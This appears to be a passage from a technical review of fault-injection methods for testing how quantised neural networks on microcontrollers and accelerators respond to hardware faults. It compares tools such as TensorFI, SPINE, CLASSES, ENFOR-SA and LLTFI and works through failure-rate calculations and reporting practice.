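This gives access to the accumulator, which neither version of TensorFI can reach. The effect of a bit flip there depends on the step at which it occurs. In the earlier example of an 8-bit layer, the running total goes from 5,000 to 4,500, and adding the bias brings it to 5,500, for an output integer of 22. Flipping the bit worth 512 after the first product changes it from 1 to 0 and lowers the output to 20, while flipping it after the last addition changes it from 0 to 1 and raises the output to 24.

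For a permanent fault, the engineer changes the function mul so that it returns the product a damaged multiplier would give. For a single transient fault, the program can run the original optimised kernel and then recalculate only the affected output, which saves most of the run time. As with TensorFI 1's copy of the graph, the engineer should first check that the modified program gives the same output as the original when no fault is injected.

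Another option is a custom operator that flips bits in a tensor and passes it on. Google's *TensorFlow operation fusion* includes the code for registering custom operators. But the extra operator adds a step to the model and could prevent the converter from merging the operators on either side.

### A damaged multiplier inside the convolution

Porsia and colleagues used the kernel method to test faults in the 32-bit multiplier of a RISC-V processor. They built a software model of the multiplier's gates with Verilator, a tool that turns circuit descriptions into C++ code, and changed TFLM's convolution code so that each multiplication went through this model. The circuit has 1,608 places where a wire can be stuck at 0 or 1, which makes 3,216 possible faults, and they tested a sample of 1,174.

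Two 8-bit numbers can form only 65,536 different pairs, so the team calculated all the faulty products once per fault and stored them in a table, because simulating the gates for every multiplication would have been slow. A GPU could then run the convolutions by looking up each product. One faulty prediction took 7 to 8 milliseconds. At that speed, running 2,000 images for each of the 1,174 faults takes about five hours per model. The paper gives the table's size as 64 KB, or one byte per product. Storing full 32-bit products would take 256 KB, which is still small.

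On traffic signs, the models' accuracy fell by an average of about 66 percentage points, almost as much as on CIFAR-10. Signed and unsigned 8-bit formats gave almost the same results. MobileNet's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 is consistent with about 90% of the faults reducing it to random guessing and the rest doing no harm.

Flipping single weights could not have shown this damage, because every convolution shares the faulty circuit. The experiment may still miss some of the defect's effects, because Porsia and colleagues sent only the convolutions' multiplications through that circuit. A real processor may also use the same multiplier for requantisation and for calculating memory addresses, in which case some of these faults would crash the program instead of changing its answer.

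### Splitting the model at a tensor

TensorFI 2 stops a Keras model after one layer, changes the output and resumes. LiteRT for Microcontrollers has no simple way to resume from a changed tensor. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, ran into this problem when they simulated faults in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They computed the faulty convolutions in their own code and built separate TensorFlow Lite models for the parts in between:

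1. Their code computes the first convolution with the faulty multiplier.
2. A small auxiliary model applies the activation function and pooling to the result.
3. Their code computes the second convolution, and another auxiliary model applies the activation and pooling.
4. A final auxiliary model runs the fully connected layers and gives the prediction.

An engineer who only wants to flip bits in layer outputs needs two models, one for the layers before the target tensor and one for the layers after it. Both models must use the same scale and zero point at the split, or the first model's integers will represent different values in the second. Branches complicate this method, as they do TensorFI 2, because the second model needs every tensor that crosses the split.

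Porsia and colleagues wanted a test image that a device could classify periodically to check its multiplier. Of 551 simulated faults, 94.93% changed the predicted digit for an ordinary test image and 96.01% did so for an image designed for the purpose. The difference is only six faults because these faults are so disruptive that almost any image works as a test.

### Flipping bits in memory on the device

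A debugger can pause a program on the real chip, change a value in memory and let the program continue. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) uses a debugger to flip weight bits in programs running on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller. The tool gets the address of each layer's weights from the compiled program. It flips one random bit, runs the test images, and adds another flip if every answer is still correct. After a wrong answer, it restores the weights and starts again, until it has 100 wrong answers for that layer.

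The experiments covered three tiny networks that classify satellite images, with between 840 and 3,744 weights. Layers near the input were the most sensitive. With 4-bit weights, the networks tolerated more flips when each weight had its own byte than when two weights shared one, because many flips hit unused bits. However, this comparison favours the larger layout because it doesn't account for the layout taking up twice as much memory, which means radiation would hit it about twice as often.

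Guimarães and colleagues report that flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights rarely caused wrong answers and instead crashed the program. This is hard to explain, because in ordinary integer arithmetic flipping the sign bit of a weight changes its value more than flipping any other bit, and a wrong weight should not crash a program. The paper gives no mechanism, so this result does not justify leaving sign bits unprotected.

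SPINE changes only stored weights, but debuggers can change more than that. *Real-time Embedded System Fault Injector Framework for Micro-architectural State Based Reliability Assessment* presents an injector that flips bits in both processor registers and RAM, and can target the operating system as well as the application. LiteRT's interpreter plans its memory use in advance, which Breier and colleagues say makes it a predictable target for attackers. This also helps testers, because a tensor should have the same address in every run.

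### Flipping bits in processor registers

A processor simulator can flip a register bit at any chosen instruction and run many tests in parallel without a board. Abich, Gava and colleagues (2021) used one in *Applying Lightweight Soft Error Mitigation Techniques* to run the image classifier MobileNet on a simulated Arm Cortex-M7. They ran 270 campaigns of 17,000 injections each, about 4.6 million in total, with weights and layer outputs of 2, 4 or 8 bits. The model used CMix-NN, a library for low-precision networks, rather than TFLM.

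On average, 86.7% of the flips left the output unchanged and 6.92% crashed the program or made it hang. The remaining 6.4% (approximately) changed the output, though not always the predicted class. The team flipped bits in all 16 of the processor's main registers, including the stack pointer and the program counter. A wrong value in either can send the processor to the wrong place in memory, causing crashes that flipping bits in weights would have missed.

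The compiler's use of registers also affected reliability. When Abich and colleagues restricted the matrix-multiplication function to fewer registers, the model did up to 4.7 times as much work before a critical failure and ran at most 1.2 times slower. Flipping bits only in the weights would have given the same result for both programs, because their weights were identical.

However, each campaign used a single input image, so the results give little information about how the effect varies between images. The team also assumed that error correction protects the memory. On a cheap microcontroller without error correction, bit flips in the weights would cause additional failures.

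Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues, in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, give the most direct evidence for the LiteRT toolchain. They ran four standard benchmark models on TFLM with CMSIS-NN kernels, on a simulated RISC-V processor. In each of 200,000 runs per program version, they flipped one register bit at a random instruction. Without protection, the results were:

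| Benchmark | Any silent change in the output | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | 35.54% | Not reported |
| Recognising spoken wake words | 17.49% | 6.22% |
| Visual wake-up detection | 13.71% | 2.41% |
| Classifying images with ResNet | 27.81% | 7.94% |

Sharif and colleagues then protected the program piece by piece, which showed where the errors came from. A checksum on the convolutions' multiplications and additions removed about 90% of the silent errors in convolution layers. The rest came from the code that adds biases, requantises and clamps. After they protected every layer, up to 0.2% of flips still changed the output, mostly through the TFLM runtime and the code that sets up the model's input and output. The original Keras model contains neither, so TensorFI cannot inject faults there.

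Sharif and colleagues also point out that protections chosen on the floating-point model may not work on an 8-bit model. They consider range checks such as Ranger ineffective in an 8-bit model because its layer outputs already use nearly the whole available range.

### When the processor skips an instruction

A fault can also change which instructions run. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic pulses and a laser on a real Cortex-M4 microcontroller, timing each pulse to make the processor skip one chosen instruction. The microcontroller ran an 8-bit clothing classifier, built with NNoM, that correctly classified 77% of the 100 test images.

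The first target was the jump that repeats the loop over the 32 filters of the first convolution. If the processor skips this jump, the loop ends and the remaining filters never run. Stopping after about half of the filters had little effect, but stopping at the first reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing. When the loop ended this early, the device often repeated its answer for the previous image because the old results were still in RAM. On a device that checks identities, this could let an unauthorised person in after an authorised one.

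Flipping bits in the weights couldn't reproduce that, because the answer depends on the previous input. TensorFI 1 can set an operator's whole output to zero, but this wouldn't reproduce the old answer either. A tester would need to save the tensor from the previous run and copy the skipped channels from it.

Skipping an instruction while the program loaded a bias usually made the bias far too large. With the laser, accuracy fell to between 26% and 41%, depending on which of four neurons the team targeted. This fault is easier to imitate, because an injector that edits biases could do much the same damage. Breier and colleagues cite a similar case, in which electromagnetic pulses corrupted weights as a device loaded them, and small 8-bit models lost up to 40% of their accuracy.

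A fault's effect also depends on the code used to compute the same convolution. In a simulation with CMSIS-NN kernels, Gaine and colleagues found that skipping one instruction made the model classify 98 of 100 images as "T-shirt". These attacks were deliberate and precisely timed, so the results don't show how often radiation would cause a skip. The pulses also crashed the board at some points in the loop.

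### Faults in the Ethos-U55

An accelerator has many registers that neither a kernel wrapper nor a debugger on the main processor can reach. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, therefore injected faults into the chip's RTL, making over two million injections for each of three networks (two image classifiers and a speech recogniser). They also compared four versions of the accelerator, with 32 to 256 multiply-accumulate units.

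The most vulnerable block was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data reaches the multipliers. The activation unit is almost the same size but was much less sensitive. The weight decoder is half the size of the block that moves data between memories but was about as sensitive. An engineer therefore can't estimate a block's risk from its area alone.

Flipping weights would have missed faults in the traversal unit, the most vulnerable block, because these faults can leave all the weights correct and still combine them with the wrong inputs. Changing layer outputs could imitate the result, but only after a hardware simulation had shown which values go wrong. Flipping weights could imitate some errors in the weight decoder, because they amount to wrong weights.

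Tyagi and colleagues conclude that none of the four versions meets the automotive ASIL D limit without protection. This conclusion is less certain than the ranking of the blocks. For the smallest version, the paper converts a limit of 0.12 FIT to 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ silent errors per 0.3-millisecond prediction, but that rate equals 1.2 FIT. Under the stricter 0.12 FIT limit, the unprotected accelerator would miss the target by more, and the protections the paper recommends might not be enough. The study also leaves out crashes, which would add to the failure rate.

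According to the abstract, the team validated its statistical tool against Arm silicon, but the method section describes validation against RTL fault injection. The validation described in the method section supports using the tool as a faster substitute for RTL simulation, but doesn't show that the tool or the simulation matches a physical chip.

### Are there ready-made tools?

Few injectors target LiteRT directly, and no tool for LiteRT for Microcontrollers appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Porsia and colleagues' modified TFLM code, written for one type of fault in one processor's multiplier. SPINE works on compiled programs and doesn't depend on LiteRT, so engineers could probably adapt it to a LiteRT program whose weights are in RAM. *SliceFI* (Meza, 2025) presents a tool that speeds up the search for sensitive bits in small edge networks, a task FKeras also performs.

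An engineer today will probably have to combine methods. Editing the model file on a PC is enough to inject faults into stored weights and biases. Wrapping a kernel takes moderate programming effort and also allows faults in accumulators and layer outputs. Flipping register bits on the board covers crashes and faults in the runtime, which the other two methods miss.

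## How can software injection be brought closer to the hardware?

Researchers have taken three approaches. Some measure the error patterns that hardware faults produce and replay them in TensorFlow. Others simulate only the circuit that the fault hits and run the rest of the model as ordinary software. Still others move the injection into compiled code or onto a programmable chip. Each approach requires some knowledge of the hardware and leaves out certain faults.

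### Replaying measured error patterns

CLASSES is an error simulator for TensorFlow that corrupts tensors in the same patterns as faults on a GPU. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, obtained the patterns in these steps:

1. They took 11 operators from the object detector YOLOv3, including three convolutions of different sizes, and wrote a small test program for each.
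2. They ran the programs on a laptop GPU with SASSIFI, an NVIDIA tool that flips bits in the registers GPU instructions use. They made 360,000 runs with one flip each.
3. They compared every output tensor with the fault-free one and kept the 137,004 that differed.
4. They grouped these by the number of wrong values, the size of the errors and their positions.

The positions mostly followed a few regular patterns:

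| Pattern | Which values are wrong | Convolutions | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | One value | 40.9% to 50.5% | 90.3% |
| Same row | Several values in one row of one channel | 12.4% to 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Bullet wake | The same position in several or all channels | 20.6% to 32.9% | 0% |
| Shattered glass | A bullet wake that also spreads along a row in some channels | 11.5% to 16.2% | 0% |
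| Random | No regular pattern | 0.2% to 1.8% | 7.9% |

An error in a convolution often produces a group of wrong values because the GPU threads share memory, so one thread's error can reach others. In an addition, each thread computes its own value without using the others' results.

CLASSES runs the model up to the chosen operator, corrupts that operator's output with a Python function, and then runs the rest of the model normally. To reproduce a bullet wake, the function picks a position and a range of channels, then corrupts that position in all but a few of those channels, chosen at random. TensorFI 2 can also corrupt several numbers in an output, but at scattered positions. CLASSES is much faster than TensorFI. For LeNet-5, 10,000 injections took about 25 seconds with CLASSES and 18 minutes with TensorFI.

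To validate the patterns, Bolchini and colleagues injected the same errors into YOLOv3 with CLASSES and SASSIFI. They called an output usable if it listed the same objects as the fault-free run, regardless of where the boxes were. The two tools agreed on whether an output was usable in 98.72% of cases. The result is encouraging, but the team reused the faults from which it had derived the patterns, so the test was not independent. The paper also gives only an average, which could be high simply because most outputs were usable. If 95% were usable, for example, a tool that called every output usable would agree 95% of the time.

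This approach requires only a GPU of the right type and an injector that works on it, not the chip's design. The team would have to repeat the measurements for a very different GPU, and perhaps for new layer shapes, since the share of bullet wakes varied considerably between the three convolutions. The code that computes the convolution may matter too. *Analyzing the Reliability of Alternative Convolution Implementations for Deep Learning Applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) studies that question using CLASSES.

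CLASSES leaves out crashes, hangs, permanent faults and the random patterns. It also leaves out faults in memories and caches, because Bolchini and colleagues assume that error correction protects them. SASSIFI reaches only the registers that instructions can use, so the patterns may not represent faults in the GPU's schedulers.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) to beams of neutrons, protons and heavy ions, and found that faults corrupted rectangular regions of a tensor. Their injector, TPU-FI, reproduces the measured faults in TensorFlow's kernels, as Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025) explains in *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection*. Coelho and colleagues report that TPU-FI's predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. However,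 the team tuned TPU-FI to its experiments, so the agreement could be weaker for other chips or models.

### Simulating only the part that the fault hits

Many accelerators contain a systolic array, a grid of processing elements that each have a multiplier and an accumulator. Inputs enter along one edge of the grid and weights along another, and each element passes them to its neighbours in the next clock cycle. Tonetto and colleagues' tool, ENFOR-SA, simulates the array of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator. In the mode they tested, each element keeps the running total of one output.

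An injection works like this:

1. PyTorch runs an 8-bit model up to the target layer.
2. The tool rewrites the layer's convolution as a matrix multiplication and picks one tile, a block of the calculation small enough for the array.
3. It sends the tile's inputs and weights to an RTL simulation of the array, flips one register bit and finishes the multiplication.
4. It copies the results into the layer's output, and PyTorch runs the rest of the model.

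ENFOR-SA injects faults without modifying the circuit description. It uses Verilator's C++ version of the circuit, which updates each register before the one that feeds it. ENFOR-SA flips a bit in the feeding register just before the update, so the target register copies the wrong value. The feeding register then receives its own correct new value. HDFIT, an older tool, adds injection code to every assignment in the circuit (632 for an 8×8 array) and took about twice as long to simulate the same layer. The two tools produced identical wrong outputs for the same faults, which confirms that ENFOR-SA injects the faults correctly. However, both tools are simulators, so this comparison doesn't test whether their results match a physical chip.

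Across ten models, ENFOR-SA was on average 6% slower than software injection, with slowdowns from 1.3% to 14.7%. Its average speedup over full-chip simulation was 569-fold, measured across five array sizes on a single layer, the first convolution of ResNet-50. With a 4×4 array, simulating that layer took 6 hours 21 minutes on the whole chip and 19.8 seconds on the array alone.

ENFOR-SA can also reproduce some control faults that TensorFI cannot. Each element adds the next product only when its "valid" signal is 1. In the earlier 8-bit example, the accumulator adds 5,000, −500 and a bias of 1,000. If the signal is wrongly 0 when the −500 arrives, the total becomes 6,000 instead of 5,500, and the output integer is 24 instead of 22. A second signal, "propagate", makes an element take over the running total of the element above. A flip in this signal also passes to every element below, so faults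 near the top of a column cause the most damage.

Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults. On average, 0.55% of faults in the simulated array and 2.98% of faults in software variables changed the predicted class. Two vision transformers (image models built on the same principle as language models) account for much of this gap. For the eight convolutional networks alone, the averages are about 0.47% and 1.36%, a 2.9-fold difference. The most vulnerable model was a vision transformer in the software tests but MobileNetV2 in the RTL simulation.

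The team attributes the gap to masking in the hardware, which software injection does not reproduce. For example, a wrong weight has no effect if the element multiplies it by zero. Part of the gap may also come from where the faults were injected, because the software faults appear to have been in layer inputs. A wrong input in software affects every output that uses it, while a wrong value in the array affects at most part of one tile.

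ENFOR-SA requires the array's RTL. It does not simulate the accelerator's memories, its activation unit or the circuits that move data. The paper tests only transient faults. A permanent fault would corrupt many tiles in every layer, so the tool would have to simulate all those tiles and would lose much of its speed.

### Two alternatives to simulating a tile

Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues (2024), in *SAFFIRA*, replace the RTL with equations that describe how values move through the array:

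T(r, s, k) = T(r, s, k − 1) + x(r, s − 1, k) × w(r − 1, s, k)

Here r and s are the row and column of an element, and k counts the products in its sum. The equation adds one product to the running total T. Two simpler equations pass the input x unchanged to the next column and the weight w to the next row.

To inject a fault, the tool changes one of these values and uses the equations to compute the values that depend on it. For example, if the array has eight columns and the fault changes x(2, 3, 5), the elements in row 2, columns 4 to 8, use the wrong value for their fifth product, so five outputs are wrong. For a permanent fault in that element, the tool changes x(2, 3, k) for every k.

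SAFFIRA needs only the array's size and the way data flows through it, so engineers can use it before the RTL exists. Tonetto and colleagues object that it misses faults in control signals and wiring. Taheri and colleagues state that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but their paper compares its speed with that of RTL simulation and doesn't compare the faulty outputs.

SAFFIRA completed 16.3 simulations per second, compared with 5.8 for an earlier framework and 0.007 for RTL. The paper also mentions 500 inferences through two convolutional layers in about 10 minutes, which is less than one per second, so a "simulation" is probably only part of an inference, such as one channel.

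*A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier framework, which simulates one channel of a convolution at RTL and runs the rest of the network as C code. The team tested 8-bit and 16-bit versions of LeNet-5 by holding one bit at 0 or 1 at an input of a processing element. They estimated that simulating 15,000 faults on 100 images would take about 35 days with conventional simulation. Their framework needed about three days, partly because it ran simulations in parallel.

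Faults near the top of the array did more damage here too, because the weights flowed downwards. But the faults affected only one channel of the first layer, so these results greatly understate the damage a permanently stuck bit would do in a chip that uses the same array for every layer.

| Tool | What it simulates in detail | Hardware knowledge | Main faults left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFOR-SA | One tile, at RTL | The array's RTL | Permanent faults; anything outside the array |
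| SAFFIRA | The array, as equations | The array's size and data flow | Control signals and wiring |
| Channel-level framework | One channel, at RTL | The array's RTL | Control signals; later layers |

According to *ALPRI-FI* (2024), even RTL lacks an accurate description of the gates inside arithmetic units, which can take up 27% to 40% of an accelerator's area. A stuck wire inside a multiplier changes the result in a way that depends on both operands, so changing a tensor afterwards generally can't reproduce the error. Simulating such a fault requires a gate-level model like the one Porsia and colleagues used for their RISC-V multiplier.

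### Injecting into compiled code

LLTFI comes from the same lab as TensorFI but works on compiled code. According to DependableSystemsLab's *LLTFI*, the tool first converts a TensorFlow or PyTorch model to ONNX, an exchange format for models. It then translates the model into LLVM's intermediate representation, where a convolution becomes a long series of loads, multiplications, additions and jumps. LLTFI can flip a bit in the result of any of these instructions, so it can corrupt partial sums, addresses and loop counters. It also records crashes and hangs.

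The University of British Columbia compared the two tools on six machine-learning programs in *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*. For single bit flips, TensorFI underestimated the programs' reliability by a factor of 3.5 on average, which most likely means that its SDC rates were 3.5 times as high as the other tool's. Agarwal (2023) explains in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults* that TensorFI assumes every fault corrupts a layer's output. In compiled code, many flips disappear before they reach that output, for instance because the program never uses the wrong value again.

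LLTFI was also 27% faster than TensorFI on average, although TensorFI is a slow baseline. Tonetto and colleagues put LLTFI's overhead at 68% on average and 117% at most.

LLTFI requires no knowledge of the chip's circuits, but UBC notes that it models faults in a CPU, not an accelerator. LLTFI also compiles the model in its own way, so the instructions it tests are not the ones that LiteRT's kernels execute on a phone or microcontroller, even if both programs compute the same function. MicroFI, a 2025 framework that Tonetto and colleagues cite, does target TensorFlow Lite on microcontrollers.

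*DLAFI* (Sadati, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extended compiled-code injection to permanent faults in systolic arrays. It models how the accelerator's scheduler assigns calculations to processing elements, so a fault in one element affects the calculations assigned to it throughout the model. It was about a thousand times faster than hardware simulation, fast enough to test object detectors and language models. Larger arrays reduced the impact of a fault, and vision models withstood faults better than language models. DLAFI needs the array's size and scheduling rules, which the team studied with RTL simulations. Its accuracy, like SAFFIRA's, is limited by how accurately it models the array.

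### Emulating the accelerator

Emulation on an FPGA requires the accelerator's full design. The emulator in *Late Breaking Result* uses a small version of NVDLA with 64 multipliers. Extra logic can replace any multiplier's output with zero or another constant. This logic doesn't slow the accelerator, which takes 4.59 milliseconds per image with or without it. Letting the user choose the constant while the accelerator runs increases the number of lookup tables by about 1.7%.

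The emulator does have a speed advantage, but the paper compares it with the wrong figure. It gives SAFFIRA's rate as 5.8 simulations per second, which Taheri and colleagues report for the 2023 channel-level framework.

The experiments covered only multipliers that always returned 0, 1 or −1. A multiplier with one stuck bit would still give many correct results, so it could do less harm, though it could do more if the stuck bit is a high-order one. Faults in registers, buffers and control logic would require additional injection logic. A full-sized accelerator may also be too large for the FPGA, so the results would then come from a smaller design with a different schedule.

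SHADOWFI works at the gate level, adding small circuits to the list of gates and connections that can imitate permanent and transient faults. In *Analyzing Hardware Accelerators' Reliability*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Limas Sierra and colleagues (2026) ran it on a cluster of FPGAs and injected 24,000 faults into a tensor core, a unit that multiplies matrices. This took 11.3 hours, compared with an estimated 327 hours in a commercial simulator. About 47% of the faults caused a relative error of 1% or more in the resulting matrix. The team didn't run a whole neural network, so the 47% isn't an SDC rate for a model.

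### Calculating a failure rate

To get from these measurements to a failure rate, an engineer adds up the contributions of the accelerator's components. Taheri and colleagues give this formula:

failure rate = sum over components of (raw fault rate per bit × number of bits × SDC rate)

The chip's manufacturer supplies the raw fault rate, and fault injection supplies the SDC rate. For a safety calculation, the chance that a fault causes any dangerous failure, including a hang, is a better measure than the SDC rate.

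A hypothetical accelerator has a limit of 10 FIT and two components, each with a raw fault rate of 20 FIT per megabit.

| Invented component | Size | Raw fault rate | Chance of failure per fault | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data registers | 5 megabits | 100 FIT | 6% | 6 FIT |
| Control registers | 0.5 megabits | 10 FIT | 60% | 6 FIT |
| Total | 5.5 megabits | 110 FIT | 10.9% | 12 FIT |

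The accelerator fails the test, but an engineer who uses TensorFI and leaves out the control registers would calculate 6 FIT and pass it. Applying the 6% to all 110 FIT gives 6.6 FIT, so the accelerator would still wrongly pass.

Counting only silent errors can produce the same mistake. Suppose that 20% of faults in the control registers cause a silent error and 40% cause a hang. If only the silent errors are counted, the control registers contribute 2 FIT, and the total of 8 FIT passes. Leaving out the hangs is justified only if the system can detect them and recover in time.

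Application-level injection can also make a safe chip appear unsafe. TensorFI and CLASSES start from a tensor that is already wrong, so their SDC rates don't account for faults that never reach a tensor. In the CLASSES measurements, only 43% of the flips in the first convolution corrupted its output. Suppose that 40% of flips in the hypothetical data registers corrupt a tensor, and 15% of those tensors lead to a failure. Then 0.40 × 0.15, or 6%, of the flips lead to a failure. Using 15% directly would give 15 FIT for the data registers alone, rather than 6.

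With 1,000 injections in each component, the 95% margin of sampling error is 1.5 FIT for the data registers and 0.3 FIT for the control registers. The combined margin is about 1.5 FIT, so the total stays above the limit even at its low end. Uncertainty in the raw fault rate can matter more because it affects every term. If the true rate were 16 FIT per megabit instead of 20, the total would be 9.6 FIT, and the accelerator would pass.

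### What a campaign report should state

Readers can judge an SDC rate only if they know exactly what the experimenters did. This example describes an invented campaign:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault model | One bit flip per prediction, lasting one clock cycle, with every bit equally likely |
| Injected component | Weight registers and accumulators in the multiplier array; no control registers |
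| Number format | 8-bit weights and layer outputs; 32-bit biases and accumulators |
| Toolchain version | Exact versions of TensorFlow, the LiteRT converter, the kernel library, the accelerator compiler and the injector |
| Sample size | 2,000 injections in each of five layers, spread over 100 images |
| Lower-level check | 500 of the same faults repeated at RTL, with the number that gave the same wrong outputs |

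The report should also define a failure. Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFIRA A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Systolic-Array DNN Accelerators*, distinguish faults that change the top-ranked class from faults that change its confidence score by more than 10% or 20%. In the 2024 SAFFIRA experiments, VGG-16's failure rate was 3.0% by the first measure and 46.5% by the 10% measure. Clear definitions also help readers find mistakes. The same table gives 84.5% for changes of more than 20%, which is impossible because every such change also exceeds 10%.

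A confidence level and a margin of error don't fully describe a sample of injected faults. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues report 24,000 faults per design, with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. About 2,400 faults would be enough for that margin, and 24,000 would reduce it to about 0.6%. The team may have divided the faults among ten parts of the design, but the paper doesn't say so. Reporting the number of injections for each component, layer and input would show how the faults were distributed.

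If the experimenters tested a toolchain version other than the deployed one, the report should name both, because the two may run different operators and instructions.

The report should identify the reference used for the lower-level check, since agreement with another simulator is weaker evidence than agreement with a beam test. It should also give separate agreement figures for harmless and harmful faults. Suppose 480 of the 500 repeated faults are harmless at RTL and the other 20 are harmful. If the software predicts all 480 harmless faults correctly but only 5 of the harmful ones, overall agreement is 97% even though the software missed three-quarters of the failures.
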